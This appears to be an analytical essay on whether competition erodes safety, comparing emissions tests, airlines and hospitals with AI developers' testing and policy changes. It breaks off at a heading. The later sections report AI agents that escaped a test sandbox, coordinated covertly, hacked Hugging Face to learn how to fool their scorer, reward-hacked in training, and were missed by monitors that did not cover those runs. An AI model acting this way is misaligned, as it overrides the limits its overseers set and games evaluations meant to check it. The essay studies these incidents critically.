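The most useful finding for policy is that extra rivals had almost no effect on pass rates for newer cars, whose test was harder to fake. One way to fake a pass is to erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the car's internal checks, which it completes only after more driving. Older cars could pass with two of these checks incomplete, but newer cars with at most one, which made the trick much harder to use on them. The stricter test therefore seems to have removed the harm from competition without removing any competitors.

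Carmakers have cheated on emissions as well. Volkswagen installed devices that detected a test and changed how the car behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports on research that used actual emissions data and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. The researchers measured competition by a company's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead.

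The testing stations are more like AI auditors than AI developers. A developer that can choose its own auditor may avoid strict ones, just as drivers avoid strict garages, and a market with many auditors would make this easier. Bond ratings are similar because the companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market. Whoever organises outside audits of AI should therefore consider carefully who picks the auditor and who pays.

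### Airlines that are short of money

Competition can also affect safety by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether less profitable ones had more accidents. Rose compared each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, with its accidents in the following year, so the cost of those accidents could not explain the lower profits.

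Airlines with operating margins 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in this sample, had 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the average rate of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The main estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years, so the link probably isn't due only to good managers making some airlines both safer and more profitable.

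The link seems strongest among small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at large ones. Data on incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no serious damage or injury, show a similar pattern. Small airlines reported 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents when their margins were one percentage point higher, and medium-sized airlines reported 2 to 3 percent fewer. At large airlines, reported incidents rose with profits. These figures are less reliable than the accident data because airlines can choose not to report an incident.

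Rose tested the effect of financial strain, which is only one possible result of competition. A more direct test came in 1978, when the United States deregulated its airlines and exposed them to much more competition. Rose's estimates show no rise in accident risk afterwards. Technology was making flying safer throughout the period, so the accident rate might have fallen faster without deregulation, but competition did not cause a surge in accidents.

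Later research found a more complicated link between profits and safety. According to BYU News, Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent. One possible reason is that managers are tempted to make small savings only when these would be enough to reach a target. If so, a company that is almost on schedule for a launch may be more tempted to shorten its tests than one that is far behind.

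Airlines have stronger reasons to be careful than AI developers do. A crash kills an airline's own customers and crew, it is widely reported, and inspectors can ground the fleet. Yet money still seemed to affect safety at small airlines, which suggests it may affect safety at AI developers too. The comparison is closest for AI companies that are losing money or have promised investors rapid growth. It offers little evidence about a rich company that hurries because it wants to win.

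### Hospitals that compete for patients

In 2006, the English government began to make hospitals compete. Every patient could choose among five hospitals, and the government paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. Before then, local agencies had bargained with hospitals over prices and patient numbers, as NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, used the reform to estimate how competition affects patients. The reform applied everywhere at once, but it exposed hospitals with many others nearby to more competition than isolated ones. They compared how results changed at the two kinds of hospital, which cancels out any trend that affected both equally, and found that competition saved lives.

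The fixed price probably matters a great deal, because a hospital that can't undercut its neighbours has to attract patients with better care. If buyers bargain over prices, a hospital can win a contract with a low price and recover the money by spending less on care that the buyer can't easily judge, so competition could make care worse. AI developers are closer to the second case because they compete hard on price.

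Hospitals are a good comparison for the everyday reliability of AI. Patients and the public both want patients to survive, so a hospital that attracts patients by improving its care helps everyone. A business that buys an AI system also wants it to work. But the comparison is poor for dangers that AI creates for people who never chose to use it.

### What the buyer wants

Competition seems to have made car tests worse and hospitals better, even though the state fixed prices for both. The table shows a possible reason for the difference.

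| Case | What earns a competitor more business or credit | Who bears most of the harm | Outside limits on cutting corners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Publishing first | Other researchers | No safety regulator | Lower quality where competition is greater |
| Emissions tests | Passing the car | People who breathe the air | Inspections and penalties | More cars pass that should fail |
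| Airlines | Cheap, convenient and safe flights | Passengers and crew | Federal safety rules | More accidents at less profitable small airlines, but no rise after deregulation |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Good care, since the price is fixed | Patients | Fixed prices | Fewer deaths |

These cases suggest that competition improves safety when the people who choose the winner can recognise the danger, care about it and take their business elsewhere. Letting buyers see how safe a product is, the condition people often cite, is not enough. Drivers could see whether a garage had passed their car, and this caused the problem, because they wanted a pass and other people breathed the fumes. In structural biology, anyone could look up the quality of a structure, but scientists still gained more from being first.

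Unreliable AI products meet these conditions, but hidden dangers and harm to outsiders mostly don't. Publishing safety test results would make hidden dangers easier to see, but the protein archive suggests publication alone is not enough. Someone also has to reward good results, or penalise bad ones, more than the market rewards speed.

### Rules that bind and rules that don't

A minimum standard can protect safety from competition, but only if companies can't easily evade it. New York had clear rules for its testing stations, and officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, with at least one at every station. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, a total equal to about 1.5 percent of the stations in the study. Stations that faced more competition were still more lenient, except where the test was hard to fake.

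Profits had no clear effect on accidents at large airlines. Rose suggests that federal inspectors may have constrained these airlines more tightly than small ones, which could explain the result. Other possible explanations are that large airlines find it easier to borrow in a bad year and that passengers know more about their safety. If regulation is the reason, the result is encouraging, because those airlines competed for passengers without letting safety vary with their profits.

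Frontier AI has few rules of this kind, and the White House Accord carries no penalties. Developers may also find it easier to pass AI tests without making their systems safer, because researchers are still working out what to test for. In that respect, a testing requirement could be closer to the emissions rules for older cars than those for newer cars. The quality of the tests may then matter more than the number of audits.

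### How large the effects are

The effects in these industries are small compared with those in the AI race models. For example, a typical difference in airline profits changed the accident rate by 7 percent, whereas a common rule in Gan's model removes most of the risk of catastrophe. If rivalry raised a 10 percent risk by the same proportion as in the airline case, the new risk would be 10.7 percent.

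The effect in AI could be larger than in these studies. They measure the effects of fairly small changes in pressure, such as one more garage or a somewhat worse year, in industries with established methods and regulators. None of them compares a fierce race for a transformative technology with no race at all. Competition in AI also shortens the time available to discover the dangers, whereas airlines and garages already know most of theirs.

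Published studies may also exaggerate the harm. Researchers who study misconduct tend to choose industries where they expect to find it, and a study that finds nothing is harder to publish. The hospital study and the fact that accidents didn't surge after airline deregulation are therefore valuable, because they show that more competition doesn't always lead to more danger.

Researchers can't yet settle the question with AI accident statistics. Rose's data cover about a thousand accidents over thirty years, barely enough to detect a 7 percent difference. Frontier AI has a much shorter history and only a handful of large developers, so an effect of the same size could exist without being detectable. For now, evidence about AI has to come from what developers did when a rival was close behind.

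## Have AI developers weakened testing and commitments because of rivals?

Since 2024, frontier developers have shortened some safety tests and loosened some commitments, and they or their staff have sometimes blamed competition. These changes are fairly well documented, but it is much harder to show that a developer would have acted differently if it had faced less competition.

### Less time for tests

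OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference began, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch first. The Journal also reported that a fuller analysis, finished after the launch, found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. If so, the short test missed a problem that a longer one would have caught. The harm was probably small, because the assessment that OpenAI published in August rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", a level at which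 its rules permitted release. The Journal's account also relies on unnamed sources. Still, this case is the most direct link between a shortened test and a competitor's schedule.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

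Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks, but they mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI may therefore still be as able to check for known dangers but less able to discover new ones.

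### Releases that strained the rules

Developers usually describe a model's safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. They have sometimes released a model before publishing this document, or in a way that seemed to break their own policies. TechCrunch reported the first two cases below. The others come from *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks these policies.

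| Release | What critics objected to | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | The model card came about three weeks later | The release was experimental, and Google had tested the model |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | It had no system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | It scored 71.9 percent on a test of lying, a week after xAI had set 50 percent as the limit for release | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
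| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI rated its cyber capability "High" but did not clearly provide the safeguards against misalignment that this rating required | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act alone for long periods |
| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | It scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google published no new risk evaluation | The earlier evaluation applied, and Google had also done further tests |

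In each case, the company argued that its rule did not cover the model in question, and none mentioned a rival. Gallagher sees a pattern in which companies set aside their commitments whenever these conflict with releasing a model. Competition would explain that pattern well.

However, these lapses may have causes other than competition. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher thinks users had been using a new, unannounced model during that week. A company in a close race might break a rule to gain a week, but a company whose product and safety teams communicate badly might break it by accident. xAI published its full safety framework six months after its own deadline. This looks more like indifference than haste, and a company can be indifferent to a rule even without rivals.

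### Permission to match a careless rival

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

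The clause is explicitly about rivals, so the connection doesn't have to be inferred here. The reasoning is also sensible for a single company. If attackers can already get dangerous help from one developer's model, refusing the same help protects few people and loses a second developer customers.

But every developer can reason this way, so one careless release could lower safeguards across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, because OpenAI could move towards the rival's level but not reach it. The clause only permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards and isn't evidence that it has done so.

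Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace the clause through the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed this if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also have had to press the US government to regulate.

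### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy set required safeguards for each level of model capability. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop developing and deploying it until they were. Many people took this as a firm promise to pause even if competitors carried on.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include keeping its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. The recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to stop government-backed hackers from stealing a model, which the old policy had required of Anthropic alone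 once its models became capable enough.

Anthropic also removed an earlier warning level for AI that can do AI research. The old policy required the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The remaining threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. A model could pass the old threshold well before reaching this one.

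Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but, as Williams and Freund stress, did not lower any safeguard already in place. On the ladder from less effort to catastrophe, this was a weakened commitment and not yet a weakened test or an incident.

### What the new policy promises about rivals

An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's conduct depends on its competitors. "Highly capable" here means able to speed up AI research enough to meet the remaining threshold.

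| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed to do so while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
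| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, the situation that race models treat as the most dangerous. Anthropic's caution would then depend on its lead, as the leader's safety does in *Racing to the Precipice*. But its obligation to delay would end all at once, rather than shrink gradually with the lead, when the company stopped believing that its lead was significant. The policy doesn't specify at what point that would happen.

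The second promise is closer to the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It depends on firms knowing what their rivals are doing, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it is very hard to learn the state of a competitor's safeguards or what its unreleased models can do. He expects little benefit or harm from the appendix as written. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and still kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

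### How far competition explains the change

Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason. Its policy describes a collective action problem, in which a developer that paused alone would let those with the weakest protections set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement to Business Insider that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

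Karnofsky gives a somewhat different account. He says that the main purpose was to correct design flaws, that he had pushed for the change since February 2025, and that he would have wanted it in any case, given the political climate. The flaws he and the company describe include:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed some of them. It switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of helping someone build a weapon was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.
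- **Safeguards that nobody can build yet.** The research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic (2026) uses this to illustrate how hard the later stages of the old policy might have been.
- **Little to gain from stopping.** Karnofsky expected that a pause without convincing evidence of danger would look like crying wolf and help rivals to raise money and recruit.

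A company without rivals would also have had the first two problems, since competition doesn't make a biological test ambiguous or a model hard to guard. But it could have waited, perhaps for years, while researchers improved the tests and the security. Anthropic thought it would be a mistake to wait when others would not. So competition probably explains why it gave up the promise to pause, though not why it needed to redesign the policy. The blogger thezvi takes a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he considers a headline that blamed competitive pressure oversimplified but not wrong.

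Anthropic and Karnofsky also differ about what kind of problem competition creates. Anthropic's policy describes it as a collective action problem, which suggests that developers would all be better off if they slowed down together. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If he is right, other developers' restraint won't persuade those companies to slow down, and only a binding rule would make them do so.

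Political pressure was another possible cause. In the same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed its limits on military use. In *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) found no clear link between the ultimatum and the new policy. Karnofsky had been working on the change for a year, so the ultimatum can't have started it.

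Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand. The Defense Department then cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios. Anthropic could evidently keep a commitment when a rival was ready to take the business. But the contract was worth only about 1 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue, which Gallagher puts at nearly $20 billion. Falling behind at the frontier would have cost the company far more, so this case doesn't show that it could just as easily have kept its promise to pause.

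### Pressure on the tests themselves

Under its old policy, Anthropic judged its own models. According to Karnofsky, if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which could have done it great damage. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

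This is firsthand testimony, and it doesn't flatter his employer. But he used it to argue for a change he wanted, and he isn't a neutral judge of whether the company's decisions were reasonable. Outsiders can't easily check whether they were, because many of the judgements could be defended either way.

The pressure came from competition combined with a rule that applied only to Anthropic. A pause would have hurt Anthropic much less if it had no rivals, and a worrying test result would have had no automatic consequence without the rule. In 2025, the stronger protections were manageable, and Anthropic adopted them without being sure they were needed. The next level would have meant a pause of perhaps several years, so the temptation to reach a convenient finding was greater.

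New York's testing stations faced a similar temptation until they had a test that was hard to fake. AI developers don't yet have such a test for most dangerous capabilities. An outside evaluator could judge instead, but it would have to be independent of the company's business.

### Is the new policy better?

Anthropic responded to this pressure by changing its policy so that admitting a serious risk no longer triggers a pause. Karnofsky expects this change to make the company's Risk Reports more honest. Anthropic will publish these reports every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If the company goes ahead partly because rivals' models pose similar dangers, it must explain how it compared them, and its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

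Anthropic will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it considers ambitious but achievable, and grade its own progress. Karnofsky thinks an achievable target motivates staff more than an impossible one. His best evidence is that under the old policy, many departments worked together to make the models harder to trick into helping with weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like the policy.

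That success is also an argument against the change, because at the time the company could not launch a model without the safeguards. Karnofsky replies that people worked hard mainly because they knew the company had publicly declared the goal and its leaders supported it. He admits it is an open question whether embarrassment alone will be enough.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the new policy and later became more positive. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting such a risk but defending the release would alarm people less than a pause would. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse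 to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

The law offers little protection against this. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but largely lets them decide what it contains. Gallagher says that Anthropic met the requirement with a separate, much thinner document, so the detailed promises in its main policy were never legally binding. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

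### Releases that developers held back

Developers have also chosen to limit or delay releases. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. That September, OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

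All three decisions gave up some sales, at least for a while, so rivalry doesn't force companies to release everything immediately. They are weaker evidence that rivalry does no harm. A company that is ahead in some ability loses little by restricting it, because customers can't get the same thing elsewhere. The decisions on Mythos Preview and Astra would be stronger evidence if the companies kept their restrictions after a competitor offered similar abilities to everyone. Meta's explanation is the company's own, and a developer whose model isn't good enough yet also has a reason to call its delay a precaution.

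Developers have also published more about their safety work. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and that some companies copied its filters against biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for this race to the top, which seems to have worked best for documents and for safeguards that slow developers only a little. Anthropic has also begun having outsiders review its Risk Reports, starting with a pilot that covered one of four kinds of threat.

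More published tests don't necessarily mean better protection. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of Alan Chan, another GovAI researcher, that developers' published evaluations may not represent how they use their models internally, where some safeguards have been switched off. Mills notes that some outside evaluators have close ties to the industry, and AI companies and safety researchers share some funders. Such evaluators may have reasons to be lenient, as New York's garages did.

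### Anthropic slows down

The clearest case of restraint is the training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, which moved the start of training from November to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as preventing misalignment.

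Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay, although it followed several months of public alarm about AI systems that had broken into other companies' computers. Anthropic has now shown that a company can slow down alone for at least six weeks, although Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had suggested earlier in the year that no company could do so without regulation.

Six weeks is short compared with the pauses the old policy might have required. Anthropic had also just listed its shares, which may have made a delay easier to afford. Amodei called the delays costly and asked for rules that apply to everyone, so he still seems to think one company can't do much more alone.

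Anthropic's shares rose on news of the decision, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have thought that a serious accident would cost the company more than a short delay, or they may have seen the decision as a sign that its next model would be very powerful. A single rise in the share price can't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that shareholders always demand speed. Nolan adds that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from former close allies in AI safety, so pressure from outside the market may have influenced the decision too.

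### Reasons and excuses

Companies' explanations are unreliable because they can overstate or understate the role of competition. A company that blames rivals for a weaker promise, as Anthropic did in 2026, makes the change look unavoidable and supports its own case for rules that would also bind its competitors. OpenAI credited better tools for its shorter tests in 2025, an explanation that makes the change look harmless. Both companies may have been sincere.

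The written policies are the strongest evidence that rivals affect commitments, because both companies made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. The evidence on testing is weaker, consisting mainly of anonymous complaints and cases found by people looking for broken promises. Launches that complete their full tests on schedule rarely make the news, so it is unclear from these cases how often developers shorten testing.

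There is also no comparison group, since every frontier developer has close rivals. Someone with access to the companies' records could instead compare launches by the same developer and check whether it spends less time on testing when a competitor is about to release something. They would need each test's start and end dates, what it covered, and how many faults appeared only after release. Better tools could explain a general fall in testing time, but they could hardly explain why tests became shorter just before a rival's launch and longer again afterwards.

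## Did competition cause the AI incidents of 2026?

Outsiders can also learn how a developer works from serious accidents, because the company has to explain what went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as web browsers.) OpenAI and a small team of outside researchers have published long accounts of the incident. These contain a lot of detail about how it happened, but much less about whether competition made it more likely.

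### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. The other was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access.

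Many agents instead began leaving each other messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

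OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the internal service. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

### What the agents were after

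OpenAI says the agents' main motive was to cheat by looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues reach a slightly different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers that ExploitGym accepts. But their instructions told them to use one particular flaw, and they acted on the assumption that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained any other way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

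OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first evening and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

This account of the motive needs some caution. The records ran to many millions of words, so Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, and agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers say the model made mistakes and may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was. Still, the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and in the quoted passages they said bluntly that they wanted to trick the scorer.

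Much of the trouble came from tasks that the agents couldn't solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a high score. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. The company says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unstable equipment and the scale of its training runs make it hard to catch them all.

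A company without rivals could also write impossible tasks or reward the wrong thing. To blame competition, one would need to show that OpenAI left these faults in place because it was in a hurry, or that it would have caught their consequences sooner without competition.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
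- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July.** The agents had overloaded the internal service until it failed. Staff investigating the failure found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, closed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt it.
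- **7 July.** OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- **19 July.** Another alert led to a fuller investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the tests.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the response that stopped the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that some early signals should have led the company to act sooner, and says that the leaders who handled the July failure did not grasp the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

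In September, a coalition of AI researchers said it had evidence that OpenAI's agents were also responsible for a cyberattack in May on a popular software service, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

Better monitoring was the easiest improvement OpenAI could have made. The company has AI systems that read agents' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. Before the incident, these monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal programming work, but not the tests in which the break-in happened. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

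OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. That reason doesn't apply to monitors, which can alert staff without making an agent worse at its task. But monitors use computing power, and OpenAI says it is now giving them significantly more. A developer in a race has other uses for that computing power, so competition could plausibly have contributed by leaving less for monitoring. OpenAI's only explanation is that its monitoring had historically concentrated on programming work rather than research.

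### What insiders allege

The most direct claim that competition was to blame comes from anonymous sources. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* says more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter told reporters that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods in a race with Anthropic to develop the best hacking abilities. Some said people had warned OpenAI that this training could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, after earlier tests showed models could escape and attempt real damage.

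OpenAI later found that training had reinforced attempts to break into forbidden systems, which supports part of this story. Its findings don't show that executives accepted the danger in order to beat Anthropic. Staff may know why their managers made a choice, but they may also be guessing, and someone who warned of an accident has a reason to stress the warning afterwards. OpenAI says it has worked hard to prevent reward hacking and has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has seen.

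Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often runs many tests at once, and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the tests' speed and the amount of data they produce. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which relays their account, also cites an employee who told TIME that nobody could patch everything "a creative AI can do". If staff couldn't keep up, more people or fewer tests would have helped, but a slower company would have had escapes too if nobody can close every gap.

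Two people who left Anthropic have made broader accusations. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", as Business Standard reports. Jon Benton, who had left shortly before, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Four days after Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei wrote that the industry should deliberately slow down when its safeguards can't keep pace, which concedes much of their point. These remarks by Coxon and Benton are evidence that people inside a leading company see a harmful race. But the two were describing the industry as a whole, so their remarks are only weak evidence about a particular test at a different company.

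### From rivalry to the break-in

Showing that a failure contributed to the break-in is easier than showing that rivalry caused the failure. The table separates the two.

| Possible link | Did it contribute? | Did rivalry cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | OpenAI documents that it restarted tests two days after finding the takeover | Outsiders infer it from the general pace of the industry |
| Overstretched staff | Insiders allege that employees struggled to keep up with the tests | Outsiders infer it |
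| Larger training runs | OpenAI documents that scale made faulty tasks harder to catch | Outsiders infer it |
| Aggressive training | OpenAI documents that training rewarded the wrong behaviour | Insiders allege a race with Anthropic |
| Late security work | OpenAI documents the missing monitors and the neglected warnings | Insiders allege underinvestment across the industry |

The restart on 7 July looks hasty in hindsight, because OpenAI didn't yet understand what the agents had been doing. But a team that believed it had found and fixed the flaws might have restarted just as quickly without a competitor. Hindustan Times reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now campaigns for AI safety, blames developers' habit of "moving fast and breaking things" on the quest for market share. He left OpenAI before these tests, so he didn't see this incident from inside the company.

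Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control* argues that OpenAI's lapses probably didn't follow its fall behind Anthropic by coincidence, and adds that the company has been losing safety leaders. The timing is consistent with competition contributing to the lapses, but also with OpenAI's models becoming capable enough to escape at about the same time. Not all investors demanded that OpenAI lead on technology, either. In February, The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that many weren't worried about it falling behind, because they saw its hundreds of millions of users as the bigger advantage.

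The research model also had no launch date, so this case differs from the shortened tests before GPT-4o's launch. If rivalry contributed, it probably did so by speeding up research rather than by bringing forward a release. Even a rumour about a competitor can change OpenAI's research plans. According to Hindustan Times, the company set its latest model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Nothing is known to have gone wrong in that experiment.

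Plans to sell shares could have added to the pressure. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, and OpenAI announced its own filing less than two weeks later. The alert that staff didn't act on came the same month. But a company about to sell shares has reasons to avoid a scandal as well as to show rapid progress, so the timing alone isn't evidence for either explanation.

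### The incidents at Anthropic

Researchers at Anthropic at first took the Hugging Face break-in as proof that their own approach was safer. Anthropic then reviewed its past tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, including those of a cybersecurity company.

The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. Anthropic and Irregular, a start-up that helps it test models, had meant to keep the tests off the internet but accidentally left them connected, so the agents didn't need to break out. Hindustan Times reports that in September Anthropic disclosed another case and acknowledged that its models had been willing to cause harm when they were intent on finishing a task.

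The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had some causes in common. At both companies, agents kept pursuing a task into unrelated systems, and barriers meant to keep them off the internet failed. Both companies also found out late, OpenAI through an alert and Anthropic by reviewing its old tests.

Other causes seem particular to one company. The message board, the hundreds of cooperating agents and the repeated neglect of warnings were part of OpenAI's case, and the mistaken connection was part of Anthropic's.

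Similar accidents happened at two rival companies, but this doesn't show that competition caused them, because the companies were also building the same kind of system. The similarity does count against explanations that depend on one company's culture. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more careful developer, and its models still got into other people's computers.

### Would a company without rivals have had the same accidents?

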